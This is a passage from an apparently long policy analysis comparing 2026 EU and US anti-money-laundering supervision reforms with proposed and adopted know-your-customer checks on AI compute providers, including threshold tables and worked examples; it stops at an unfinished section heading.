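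AMLA received 325 responses and published its final version on 30 September 2026, promising less complexity and lower compliance costs. *AMLA-RTS zur Kundensorgfalt* (2026), a German summary by Mittelstand Cafe, reports that the final text changed firms' discretion over screening for politically exposed persons, ownership structures and existing customers, three of the subjects in dispute.

The timetable is tight. Article 28 of the Regulation, *Regulatory technical standards on the information necessary* (2024), required AMLA to submit the standards by 10 July 2026. It announced that it had done so on 1 October. AMLA proposes that the standards apply six months after they enter into force, which normally happens twenty days after publication. The Commission would therefore have to publish them by about 21 December 2026 for them to apply when the Regulation takes effect. Otherwise firms would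 start with the Regulation alone, which AMLA considers too general to ensure consistent checks.

### Consistency or a legal checklist

Uniform rules should help most where expectations conflict. A bank that serves customers in ten countries could use one list of identity details instead of ten, and an inspector in one country could not demand an extra document simply because local law required it. The British mortgage broker who collected enough papers to satisfy several lenders would also gain, at least for basic identity details. Such rules cost little to follow once a firm has built them into its application form.

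The case for uniformity rests on reasoning and supervisors' experience. AMLA had no figures on what the standards would cost or save, and decided that collecting them would burden firms too much. When it rejected separate standards for different sectors, it argued that specific rules could stop firms from concentrating on higher risks, or from using measures that work equally well or better. That argument also applies to the fixed lists it kept.

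Banks may also treat a list of options as a list of requirements. If the law requires "at least one" of eight kinds of information, a confident bank can ask for one, while a bank that has just paid a heavy fine may ask for all eight to be safe. Unger and van Waarden expected courts to turn risk-based duties back into rules, but in the EU the legislature and its new agency have done much of this before the courts. These rules will also be harder to change than British industry guidance, since AMLA itself describes updating technical standards as a lengthy process.

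Inspectors can still disagree about whether an ownership structure has a sensible rationale or a customer's wealth has a lawful source. AMLA expects to answer some questions of interpretation with further guidance, which would add to what firms have to read. On 2 December 2026 it published two more sets of guidelines, one on assessing risks across a whole business and the other on monitoring customers. *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) emphasises that the second set deals with changes in who owns a customer. Without such monitoring, a bank that identified the four sisters correctly in 2027 might miss a sale of the hotel the following year.

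The guidelines on risk assessment are meant to prevent mechanical compliance. Paperjam's *Risque anti-blanchiment*, a report from Luxembourg, explains that firms will have to demonstrate how their controls reduce their risks. Firms there already had to assess their risks, so the change is in the proof required. A bank could respond by showing that its monitoring had caught suspicious payments or by producing a longer document, and whether the guidelines work will depend on which of these its inspectors accept.

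## The United States proposes limits on bank examiners, 2026

While the EU was writing more detailed duties for firms, the United States proposed limits on what examiners could demand of banks. In April 2026 FinCEN, the Treasury agency that receives suspicious activity reports, proposed that a bank with well-designed controls should face serious action only if it significantly or systemically failed to carry them out. The Federal Reserve issued a similar proposal in July for the banks it supervises. In November FinCEN proposed ending repeated checks on who owns a company. None of the three was final by early December 2026.

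### How examiners filled in a general duty

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 is the basis of American anti-money-laundering law. In 1992 Congress let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' controls, and in 2001 the Patriot Act made such controls compulsory. Every bank must have internal policies, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing, as well as continuing customer due diligence, which FinCEN added later. The law also contains precise rules, such as the requirement to report cash transactions above $10,000, but it does not specify how many people should review unusual payments or how quickly.

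Banks learned from their examiners which controls were enough. Four federal agencies share the examinations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) examines credit unions, and the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divide the state-chartered banks. In 2005 the federal regulators published a joint examination manual, which they have since revised. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), the full text of the April proposal, explains that examiners use the manual's risk-focused procedures and examine each bank every 12 to 18 months. In a 2019 joint statement, the regulators and FinCEN repeated that examiners spend more time on a bank's riskier activities.

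Formally, both the banks' duty and its supervision were risk-based. But when a manual lists the documents examiners should ask for, banks also learn which documents to prepare. For example, FinCEN's rule for banks does not explicitly require a risk assessment, but many banks write one every year, some because their regulators require or expect it.

Banks have complained for years that examiners are inconsistent. FinCEN received 111 responses when it consulted on reform in 2020, and some respondents said that a bank can hardly set priorities if examiners' expectations are unclear or vary. In 2021, firms also worried that examiners would expect them to apply bank regulators' guidance on managing the risks of statistical models to software that looks for money laundering. A bank that wanted to switch off a useless alert might then have to document the change as if it were revising a model of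 loan losses. FinCEN, which had no part in the guidance, agreed that the guidance might suit these systems badly.

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has complained that supervision too often involved a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". This evidence is weaker than the European Banking Authority's review of seven supervisors, because it comes from firms that want lighter supervision and a government that has promised it. FinCEN called the benefits it expected from reform "nonquantifiable". But it accepted the complaint of defensive conservatism, referring in its economic analysis to a need, "real or perceived", for banks to do excessive work solely to protect themselves from excessive supervisory action.

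FinCEN estimates that federally regulated banks and credit unions spend between $3.7 billion and $5.4 billion a year on their controls. It extrapolated the figure from two older surveys and warned that reliable data are scarce. The estimate looks low beside the nearly €1.4 billion that banks in the much smaller Netherlands spent in 2021, perhaps because one of the surveys covered community banks. The estimate does not separate spending on useful checks from spending on defensive ones.

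### The 2020 Act and a failed first attempt

The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, lists facts that the Treasury and the bank regulators must take into account when they set standards and when they examine banks. These include that banks spend private money partly for the public's benefit, and that the country wants to extend financial services to people who have little access to them. The Act also states that a bank's controls should be risk-based, directing more attention and resources toward higher-risk customers and activities "rather than toward lower ...".

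This wording went further than the international standard at the time. FATF still only allowed governments to permit lighter checks, whereas Congress described shifting effort away from low-risk customers as part of good controls. The Act also required the Treasury to publish national priorities, which examiners would have to consider. FinCEN published eight in June 2021, including fraud.

FinCEN first tried to put the Act into its rules in July 2024. It proposed that a bank's controls should focus resources in a manner that "takes into account higher risk and lower-risk customers and activities". None of the 86 public comments supported this wording. Commenters asked FinCEN to copy the Act instead, because they feared that examiners would otherwise penalise banks for doing what the Act encouraged. For example, if a bank moved four of its twelve analysts from students' accounts to import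 companies, an examiner could still ask why the students now got less attention. Under the 2024 text, the bank could answer only that it had taken the students' low risk into account, whereas the Act's wording would let it reply that Congress wanted the analysts moved.

They also objected to a new formal duty to assess risk, which they thought would become a "check-the-box" exercise for banks that already assessed their risks. Several complained that the whole proposal was too prescriptive. FinCEN has abandoned the proposal.

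Meanwhile, the agencies made some narrower changes. An order in mid-2025 let banks obtain a customer's taxpayer number from a third party instead of the customer. In October 2025 FinCEN and the regulators published answers to common questions about suspicious activity reports, to spare firms work that was no use to the police. In February 2026 a FinCEN order excused banks from identifying a company's owners every time the company opened another account. Like South Africa's Exemption 17, the two orders let a bank see exactly which step it may skip, and the bank does not have to defend the decision.

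### What FinCEN proposed in April 2026

The April proposal covers about 369,000 businesses, most of them agents of money transfer companies and similar firms. The limits on supervisors apply only to banks.

Under the proposal, a bank has an effective programme if it establishes and maintains one. To establish a programme, the bank must design policies based on its own assessment of risk, arrange independent testing and staff training, and appoint a responsible officer in the United States. To maintain it, the bank must carry out the design "in all material respects". FinCEN wants examiners to state whether a bank has failed to establish its programme or failed to maintain it, because bad procedures need a different remedy from a failure to follow good ones.

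Designing a programme is a continuing duty. If a bank starts serving a new region or selling a new product, it has to reassess its risks promptly and change its policies if necessary. A bank whose programme was adequate in 2027 could therefore fail the design test in 2029 if its risks had changed and it had not updated the programme.

The proposal also adopts the Act's wording on resources, so a bank's policies would have to direct more attention toward higher-risk customers "rather than toward lower-risk" ones. FinCEN does not prescribe a method of assessing risk. A community bank could rely on its staff's knowledge of local businesses instead of a scoring model. That would suit the bank in the earlier example, which knew the restaurant's owners and knew that their customers usually paid by card.

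FinCEN also says examiners should not substitute their own subjective judgement for the bank's or engage in "regulatory second-guessing" of its reasonable decisions about risk and resources. On this view, the inspector who wanted to raise the restaurant's score from 3 to 4 should drop the point, as long as the bank had a sensible method and followed it. Examiners would still check whether the bank's use of resources followed from its risk assessment, and whether it failed to deal with a known shortage of staff or money that was undermining its controls.

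However, these remarks are in FinCEN's explanation of the rule, not in the text that would become law. That text would require policies to be "reasonably designed", so an examiner who thinks a bank's score is too low could still argue that the scoring method was unreasonable.

Under the proposal, a bank that has properly established its programme would face enforcement by FinCEN, or a "significant" supervisory action by a regulator using authority delegated by FinCEN, only if it had a significant or systemic failure in carrying the programme out. A supervisory action would count as significant if the regulator identified a fault in writing, told the bank what to correct, and called for significant or programme-wide remedies. Examiners could still make informal observations and suggestions.

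Unless the problem was urgent, the regulator would have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice, and the evidence, before taking a significant action. It would have to consider FinCEN's view but could act even if FinCEN disagreed. FinCEN's director would consider, among other things, whether the bank had given the police highly useful information or used artificial intelligence effectively to monitor payments. FinCEN hopes the regulators will be more consistent if one agency sees all the significant cases.

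Under the proposal, the regulator could act as freely as it can now on faults of design, where a bank never established an adequate programme or let its programme fall out of date.

### A backlog of alerts under both regimes

Imagine a bank whose software flags 1,000 payments a month. Its procedures give analysts 30 days to decide whether each one is suspicious. Two of its eight analysts leave in March, and when an examiner arrives in September she finds 200 alerts older than 30 days, about 3% of the alerts since March. The managers had seen the backlog in their monthly reports, approved overtime and hired two replacements.

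Today the examiner's agency can treat the delay as isolated and mention it in passing, or it can demand a written plan, outside validation and a new review of old alerts. It can justify either response because the bank has broken its own procedure.

Under the April proposal, the examiner would first ask whether the design was sound. It was, because the bank had a reasonable deadline and, before the departures, enough staff to meet it. The backlog would therefore be a fault of implementation, and probably a minor one, because the managers noticed it and acted. The table compares this case with two worse ones.

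| What the examiner finds | Today | Under the April proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 200 late alerts, which managers are clearing | Anything from a passing remark to a demand for a formal plan | Informal comment |
| 3,000 late alerts, which managers have ignored for a year | Formal demand or penalty | Formal demand or penalty, as a significant failure of implementation |
| No alerts at all from a new app, because the bank never assessed its risks | Formal demand or penalty | Formal demand or penalty, as a failure of design |

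The change therefore matters most for small faults, and its value to a bank depends on how often examiners now treat small faults severely.

The app is harder to classify than the table suggests. FinCEN's examples of poor implementation include monitoring systems that miss "material volumes or types of transactions", but it treats a failure to update the programme for a new product as a design fault. A gap in the monitoring of a new app could be either. An examiner who wants to act has a reason to call it a design fault, while the bank has a reason to call it an implementation fault. In the South African and British disputes, banks and inspectors argued about how risky a customer was. American banks and examiners might also argue about whether a fault is one of design or implementation.

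Because examiners would judge implementation against the bank's own procedures, a bank would also have an incentive to promise less in them. A bank that gave its analysts 60 days, for example, would have had a much smaller recorded backlog. The requirement that procedures be reasonably designed limits this tactic but does not establish whether 60 days is reasonable.

The informal comment in the first row could carry more weight than it seems to. FinCEN lists examiners' "observations, suggestions, or other informal comments" among the ways a bank might learn that its programme is not working, and says that a bank risks formal action if it does not reasonably address such warnings. A cautious bank would probably treat a suggestion as an instruction, as the British company did when an FCA inspector pressed it to adopt another firm's system.

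The higher bar also seems to apply only to action over the programme itself. If one of the 200 late alerts involved a payment that the bank should already have reported, the bank would have broken a separate duty to report, and the proposed text does not protect it from action over that breach.

### The Federal Reserve's version

The OCC, FDIC and NCUA issued a matching proposal in April. The Federal Reserve did not join them, although it had joined the regulators' 2024 proposal. It published its own version on 7 July 2026, after a 6–1 vote. Orrick's *Fed proposes risk-based BSA/AML program requirements for supervised banks* (2026) puts the number of institutions the Fed's proposal would cover at 858.

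The Federal Reserve (2026) said it intended its changes to align with those of the other agencies, and both versions separate design from implementation and include the higher bar. However, the Federal Reserve left out the duty to consult FinCEN. It gave no reason but asked the public whether to add that duty. Davis Polk's *Proposed AML/CFT program rules provide new framework for AML/CFT supervision and enforcement* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that advises banks, suggests that the Federal Reserve may have wanted to reaffirm its independence while courts and politicians dispute how far a president can control such agencies.

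The omission undermines the aim of consistency. If the proposals became final unchanged, a regulator would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice of a serious action against one bank, while the Federal Reserve's rule would require no notice for a similar bank. FinCEN's draft also lists the Federal Reserve among the agencies that must consult it when they use its delegated authority, so one of the two texts probably has to change. *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that it is unclear whether the Federal Reserve and FinCEN will even continue to consult informally.

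Governor Michael Barr cast the vote against the proposal. In *Statement on the Proposal for Bank Anti-money Laundering Programs*, Barr (2026) objected to a "new, undefined standard" for enforcement and for matters requiring attention, which are written demands that a bank correct a problem. He feared that the words "significant or systemic" might make it harder for the Federal Reserve to show whether a bank had a compliant programme.

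### Ownership checks and a new list

Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), which draws on a Treasury announcement of 17 November, describes three changes in FinCEN's November proposal on customer due diligence. The change most welcome to banks would write February's relief order into the rules. If a hotel company opened a current account, a payroll account and a deposit account, the bank would identify and verify its owners once instead of three times. The bank would still have to keep its information about them up to date according to the risk.

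Another change moves toward rules by specifying what a bank must obtain about each owner. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal also concerns immigration status. The bank would have to collect the same information from the owner of a village bakery as from the owner of an offshore trading company. This part of the proposal resembles Article 22 of the EU Regulation more than it resembles FinCEN's April proposal.

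The remaining change would state explicitly that banks can collect more information about owners if it may help reduce risk or address "supervisory concerns". This would openly allow banks to collect some information because a supervisor might want it, which is close to the definition of defensive conservatism, although Bessent presented the whole package as cutting unnecessary burden. After a difficult examination, a bank could cite the provision when customers object to extra questions.

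Ownership information from banks may also matter more to investigators now that American companies no longer have to report their owners directly to FinCEN. FinCEN finalized the rule ending that duty in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), and it took effect on 14 August. The public can comment on the November proposal for 60 days after its official publication, so the proposal cannot become final before 2027.

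The programme proposals are further along. The comment period on FinCEN's proposal closed on 9 June and on the Federal Reserve's in early September, but Morrison Foerster still described both as proposals in late October. FinCEN plans to put its final rule into effect 12 months after issuing it, so banks would not be subject to it before December 2027.

### Would banks do less, and should they?

FinCEN's main argument was that banks know their customers and risks better than the government does. It also repeated an earlier point from FATF and the Dutch central bank that a bank can have an effective programme and still miss some criminals. Several banks had urged FinCEN in 2024 to make clear that "effective" does not mean "perfect". FinCEN added that examiners who cannot see how hard a bank is trying may rely on poor substitutes that are easier to measure. Economic models of reporting describe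 the same problem, in which a government sees a bank's reports but not its effort.

FinCEN also hopes that banks will feel less pressure to close accounts. It cites figures showing that 4.2% of American households, about 5.6 million, had no bank account in 2023, but cautions that nobody knows how many of them lack one because of money laundering controls.

Several law firms doubt that the proposal would change much. Davis Polk notes that the examination manual already tells regulators to consider enforcement for systemic or repeated violations, and that regulators' guidance separates these from isolated or technical ones. McGuireWoods' *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) traces the same policy to 2014, when FinCEN's then director said it would take civil action over "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures". Making the policy binding would add little if regulators have followed it all along,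 but if they have not, a rule that banks can cite against an examiner might help more than another statement of policy.

The proposal's vague wording is a weakness in either case. Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain't Exactly Clear* lists terms that FinCEN does not define precisely, such as "reasonably designed", "in all material respects" and "promptly". In its request for comments, FinCEN asks twice whether banks need a clearer explanation of a "significant or systemic failure". Davis Polk expects examiners in different agencies to interpret "in all material respects" differently, which could recreate the conflicting expectations that the proposal is meant to resolve.

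Consultation might reduce some of these differences, but FinCEN had only about 225 employees in January 2026 and no bank examiners, while between 8,000 and 10,000 federal examiners review compliance with the law. FinCEN could therefore delay cases or let them proceed with little review. Davis Polk also identifies a legal obstacle, a federal statute that bars the Treasury secretary from intervening in the OCC's proceedings unless the law specifically allows it.

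A more serious objection is that weaker enforcement would excuse poor controls. The law firm Riker Danzig reports in *The Federal Reserve Proposes New Anti-Money Laundering Rules for Banks* that in June Barr pointed to a fall in matters requiring attention at large banks, to about half their 2024 level by the end of 2025. That count covers every kind of problem, not only money laundering, but it suggests that supervision was already easing before anyone raised the threshold for enforcement.

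Experience abroad gives the objection some force. An examiner who had to respect banks' judgement might have hesitated to challenge the self-serving risk ratings that the FSA found in Britain in 2011. FinCEN addresses the worst cases by warning against "paper programs" that meet the requirements only on their face. Its example is a bank that keeps treating a type of customer as low-risk after its own tests show that the type is high-risk. Such a bank would fail the design test and lose its protection, but a bank that avoided testing its customers' risk would be harder to catch.

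The Italian study supports the same conclusion, since inspections changed banks' reporting mainly when they led to action. If American examiners turned more of their findings into informal comments, banks might pay less attention to them. But American banks started from a different position. They faced heavy penalties, and the number of reports they filed had quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, so some of the work they dropped might have had little value.

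In its economic analysis, FinCEN predicts that banks will move resources from low-risk to high-risk customers and that the net change in cost will be hard to distinguish from zero. FinCEN nevertheless promises in its one-page summary to "reduce unnecessary regulatory burden". Both could be true if banks replaced pointless work with useful work, but customers would notice a difference only if banks stopped asking low-risk people for documents.

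That depends on whether banks trust the new limits. FinCEN expects the economic effects to be greatest where firms most trust supervisors to keep their commitment. It gives this as one reason banks may respond more than other businesses, whose supervisors would have no such limits. But the consultation process would give FinCEN a detailed record of each bank's serious faults, including confidential examination papers. Davis Polk warns that a later administration could use this record to pursue banks more aggressively. A bank that cuts its checks on low-risk customers in 2028 may have to defend that decision to regulators appointed by another president.

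## Checking compute customers by the scale of training

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and many developers rent them from a compute provider such as Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud or Amazon Web Services. In 2023 two researchers proposed that the United States require these companies to check their largest customers, much as banks check theirs. The US Commerce Department proposed checks on all foreign customers in January 2024 but has not enacted them. In November 2026 it adopted a narrower rule covering customers from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. None of these measures has a track record yet, so banks' experience is the best available guide to how they would work.

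### The 2023 proposal

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed to a gap in American export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. They advised against banning such rentals, partly because American companies could lose business. A provider can also see how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time, whereas an exporter cannot take back a chip.

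Under the scheme, a provider would check any customer whose training compute reached a threshold. The proposed starting threshold was about the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the scheme would cover only a handful of models, whose developers could afford the paperwork. Providers bill for each chip by the hour, so they can already estimate how many operations a customer uses without looking at the customer's data.

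The provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and verify the details against official registers. For each owner it would record nationality, date and place of birth, home address and an official identity number. It would also ask what the computing was for and later watch for changes, such as a company that had planned to run an existing model but seemed to be training a new one. Egan and Heim expected customers to have most of the information ready because their banks already ask for it.

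The provider would report customers who matched the government's "high-risk" profile. Possible signs include being on a sanctions or export control list, having directors with posts at research institutions in a country of concern, having unclear funding, and requesting far more computing than leading models need.

Egan and Heim also drew warnings from banking. Developers might divide a training project between accounts or providers, just as depositors had split their cash to stay below the $10,000 reporting line. Providers would therefore need to share customer information, which American antitrust law may restrict. Customers might also hide behind shell companies. Because strict American checks could push customers to providers elsewhere, Egan and Heim wanted an international body like FATF to align the rules.

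Egan and Heim drew their lesson about penalties from the 1980s. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Egan and Heim concluded that a regulator should coach providers but also issue "non-trivial penalties for deliberate non-compliance". They did not discuss the period after 2001, when fines reached tens of millions of dollars and FinCEN began to complain of defensive reports.

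### American rules since 2024

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, verify the identity of their foreign customers. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to a 2021 presidential order on cyberattacks and a later one on AI.

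According to Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), providers would also have to report AI training when they had "knowledge" of a deal with a foreign customer that could result in a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, and officials could infer that awareness from wilful blindness.

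Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that the Commerce Secretary could grant exemptions, and that the duties would apply in addition to export control and sanctions law. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries, rather than customers, into tiers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes national quotas, each equivalent to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which a country could double by giving the United States certain assurances.

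The AI Diffusion Rule also controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The rule made an exception for small amounts of computing power, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

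Two rules adopted in 2026 require checks on people who use chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, lets companies apply to sell certain chips to China. The applicant must certify that the buyer will use "rigorous" customer checks to keep out unauthorised remote users, and must list any remote users based in China, Russia and six other places, or owned by companies based there. An official can check the list for completeness, but has to judge whether the buyer's procedures are rigorous.

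The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies from Macau or the embargoed countries, which include China. A data centre that starts serving such companies later must get a licence itself. Data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their indirect owners. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

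### A thousand chips for thirty days

Suppose a company rents 1,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and the company's software keeps the chips 40% busy on average. The total is

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10^24 operations.

Suppose also that a regulator sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the number in the AI Diffusion Rule. The company has used about a hundredth of that. At the same rate, it would reach the threshold in about eight years, but it could reach it in a month by renting 100,000 chips.

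Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. They also suggested a tiered version of their scheme, with light checks for everyone and full checks in the top tier. The hypothetical tiers below combine these ideas.

| Total operations | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| Below 5 × 10^25 | Confirms the customer's identity, compares the name with sanctions and export lists, and counts chip-hours |
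| 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 | Asks about the customer's plans and starts the full checks, with a second warning at 8 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 and above | Must have verified the owners and asked about the purpose; monitors use, reports high-risk customers, and ends access if the checks are incomplete |

The company is in the lowest tier. The provider confirms who it is, finds no match on the lists and keeps counting the compute it uses for training. The provider does not need to identify the company's owners or ask what the model is for.

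The answer changes under the November rule, which measures the speed of the chips instead of the total work they do. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of speed in American export law. Perkins Coie's figures imply about 15,800 units for each high-end chip, which puts the threshold at about 760 chips. A company with 1,000 of these chips is over the threshold from its first day, however little it uses them.

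| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What the 1,000-chip customer would face |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Researchers' proposal | No full checks, because its training compute is far below the threshold |
| Commerce Department rule of January 2024 | Proposed, not enacted | An identity check if it is foreign, and a report if the provider knows it could be training a large model useful for cyberattacks |
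| AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights | Never enforced, formally rescinded in November 2026 | No control, because the model is too small |
| Commerce Department rule of November 2026 | In force | A licence requirement for the chips, if the customer is Chinese and the data centre is overseas |

### What the threshold leaves to judgement

A threshold is close to a rule only if the regulator also publishes a method for counting operations. A provider knows how many chip-hours a customer used but may not know how busy the chips were. If it assumes full use, the company's total is 2.6 × 10^24 operations instead of 10^24, which makes no difference because both are far below the threshold. But a customer who rents 60,000 chips for 30 days has used 6.2 × 10^25 operations at 40% use and 1.6 × 10^26 at full use, so two providers that assume different levels of use could put it in different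 tiers.

Not all rented computing goes into the final model, either. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total use may be two to four times what the training run needs, because of experiments. A regulator could settle both questions in a page of instructions, for example by telling providers to count every chip-hour at a fixed rate. The result would be inaccurate for some customers but consistent across providers.

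Deciding whether a customer or its purpose is dangerous requires judgement. For example, three customers might each rent 100,000 chips for a month, just enough to pass the threshold. One is a well-known AI developer, another is a new company backed by an investment fund that will not name its investors, and the third is a research consortium with a director who also holds a post at a Chinese university. The last two show warning signs from the 2023 proposal, but one sensible provider could accept either of them after asking questions, while another could report both. By contrast, anyone can look up whether a customer's name is on an export control list.

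The provider also has little evidence of what the customer is doing. Cloud companies promise privacy, and some offer "confidential" computing that prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Training a model and running one for millions of users both take a lot of computing, so heavy use alone doesn't show which the customer is doing. Egan and Heim suggest starting with what the provider can already see, such as the type of chips, how they are connected and how long they run.

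This resembles the Dutch bank bunq's use of payments to infer the purpose of an account, but a compute provider can infer less from chip-hours, because it can tell that a customer is probably training something but not what.

### Tick-box checks and changing expectations

A checklist does little harm when a compute provider only has to count operations and search a list of names. Tick-box compliance is more likely when the provider has to judge a customer's purpose. Bank supervisors can test how well a bank judged its customers because police investigations eventually expose some of them as launderers. A supervisor of compute providers would have very few proven cases to learn from, and Egan and Heim expect providers to understand the technology better than the government does. An inspector would therefore probably look for a signed statement of purpose and a copy of each director's passport,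 so providers would collect those.

This paperwork would burden few customers if the threshold stayed high. The government could also read every report, because a handful of developers cannot produce the flood of defensive reports that worried FinCEN. The 2024 proposal would give less assurance because its reporting duty covers training that "could result" in a dangerous model, and a provider afraid of penalties might report every large foreign order.

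Expectations for data centres have already changed. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and confirmed this in 2014. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reported that in June 2026 the Bureau told genuine data centre operators who were otherwise following the rules that they need not stop using their chips. Five months later, the Bureau gave data centres that already served Chinese companies on a large scale 90 days to obtain a licence "or face future export restrictions".

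Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". Even if a government has good reason to close a gap in its controls, a data centre that followed the earlier advice now has less reason to trust informal reassurance, and may refuse customers whom the current rule allows.

### Which customers a provider would refuse

In the crying-wolf model, a provider refuses a customer when the expected penalty exceeds the profit. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour, a quarter of which is profit, and a provider that makes a mistake has a 1 in 10 chance of a $25 million fine.

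| Customer, for 30 days | Provider's profit | Provider refuses if the chance of a dangerous customer exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Student with 1 chip | $360 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Company with 1,000 chips | $360,000 | 1 in 7 |
| Developer with 100,000 chips | $36 million | Never |

The expected fine is at most $2.5 million, so the provider would keep the largest customer even if it were certain of the danger. It would turn the student away over a small doubt, such as an unfamiliar foreign university. The prices are invented, but the British regulator found the same pattern in 2011, when private banks accepted weak explanations from rich clients. Egan and Heim's proposal would largely avoid the problem with students because it puts the full duties only on the largest customers. It would make the problem with large customers worse if it relied on fines alone. The proposal would also let the government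 order a provider to stop serving a customer, which is a more useful power.

Under the November rule, the Bureau says it may consider export bans, or a place on its list of restricted companies, for foreign firms involved in evasion. These penalties are worse than a fine because a data centre in Malaysia that depends on American chips could lose its whole business. One Chinese customer brings in a small part of its revenue, so the data centre may refuse anyone with Chinese investors, including customers who need far fewer than 760 chips.

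Uncertainty about how to count computing power could add to data centres' caution. The rule adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, and Morrison Foerster lists both the threshold and the counting method among the main issues for public comment, which is open until 19 January 2027. If a data centre had to count all its Chinese customers together, ten start-ups with 100 chips each would exceed the threshold, and the easiest solution would be to drop a few of them.

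### Choosing among designs

Published tiers give providers certainty but show customers what to avoid. A developer who needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations could run a quarter of them with each of four providers, and none would see enough to trigger even the first warning. Egan and Heim expect such cases to be rare, because training works best on one large group of closely connected chips. They also expect most customers to be far below the threshold or well above it. That second expectation is probably true of a market without a threshold, but once the threshold exists, some developers will have a reason to stop just short of it.

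The threshold also has to change over time. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that the computing used for training was doubling every six to twelve months. If that continued for three years, the largest training runs would be 8 to 64 times bigger, and a threshold fixed at the 2023 level would cover many companies far from the frontier. Regular reviews would solve this, but each review changes who must comply. Announcing a new threshold a year ahead would give providers time to adjust, but it would slow the response to a sudden advance.

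An exemption for small customers is easier to apply when it depends on quantity rather than purpose. South Africa's redrafted exemption for basic bank accounts worked reasonably well because a bank could see whether an account stayed within the limits. A compute provider can count a customer's chips just as easily. The November rule's exemption for recommender systems is harder to apply because a social media company could use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a general-purpose model at night. The provider would have to take the customer's word or monitor the customer more closely.

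A single supervisor would prevent some of the conflicts that British firms reported under 26 supervisors. Egan and Heim proposed one new unit in the Commerce Department, drawing on expertise from elsewhere in government. But several agencies can still share responsibility, as they did for the November rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for AI, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. If a data centre asks what "robust due diligence" means, the Bureau may have to ask those two bodies. A single American unit would also not resolve differences between countries' rules, which are the reason banks do not use the international exemption for small payments across borders.

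Protecting providers who make reasonable judgements would make them less likely to refuse customers just to avoid penalties. The American proposals of 2026 would similarly protect banks by reserving serious action for significant or systemic failures. Egan and Heim's wish to penalise "deliberate" non-compliance is consistent with this, since a provider that asked sensible questions and recorded the answers would not have broken the rules deliberately.

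Such protection is risky where the provider has the most to gain from a generous judgement. If a customer is spending $100 million, sales staff have a strong reason to accept a vague account of its funding. Providers should therefore have some fixed duties for customers above the threshold, such as refusing any on an export control list and reporting any that will not name their owners. Protection could then cover the remaining questions, such as how much weight to give one director's foreign post.

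None of these designs deals well with a provider that trains its own models, as Google and Microsoft do. Such a provider has no customer to check, so a supervisor would have to inspect the provider's use of chips directly. Egan and Heim thought such companies might have to keep similar records, but doubted that existing powers would cover them.

### Dangerous models below the threshold

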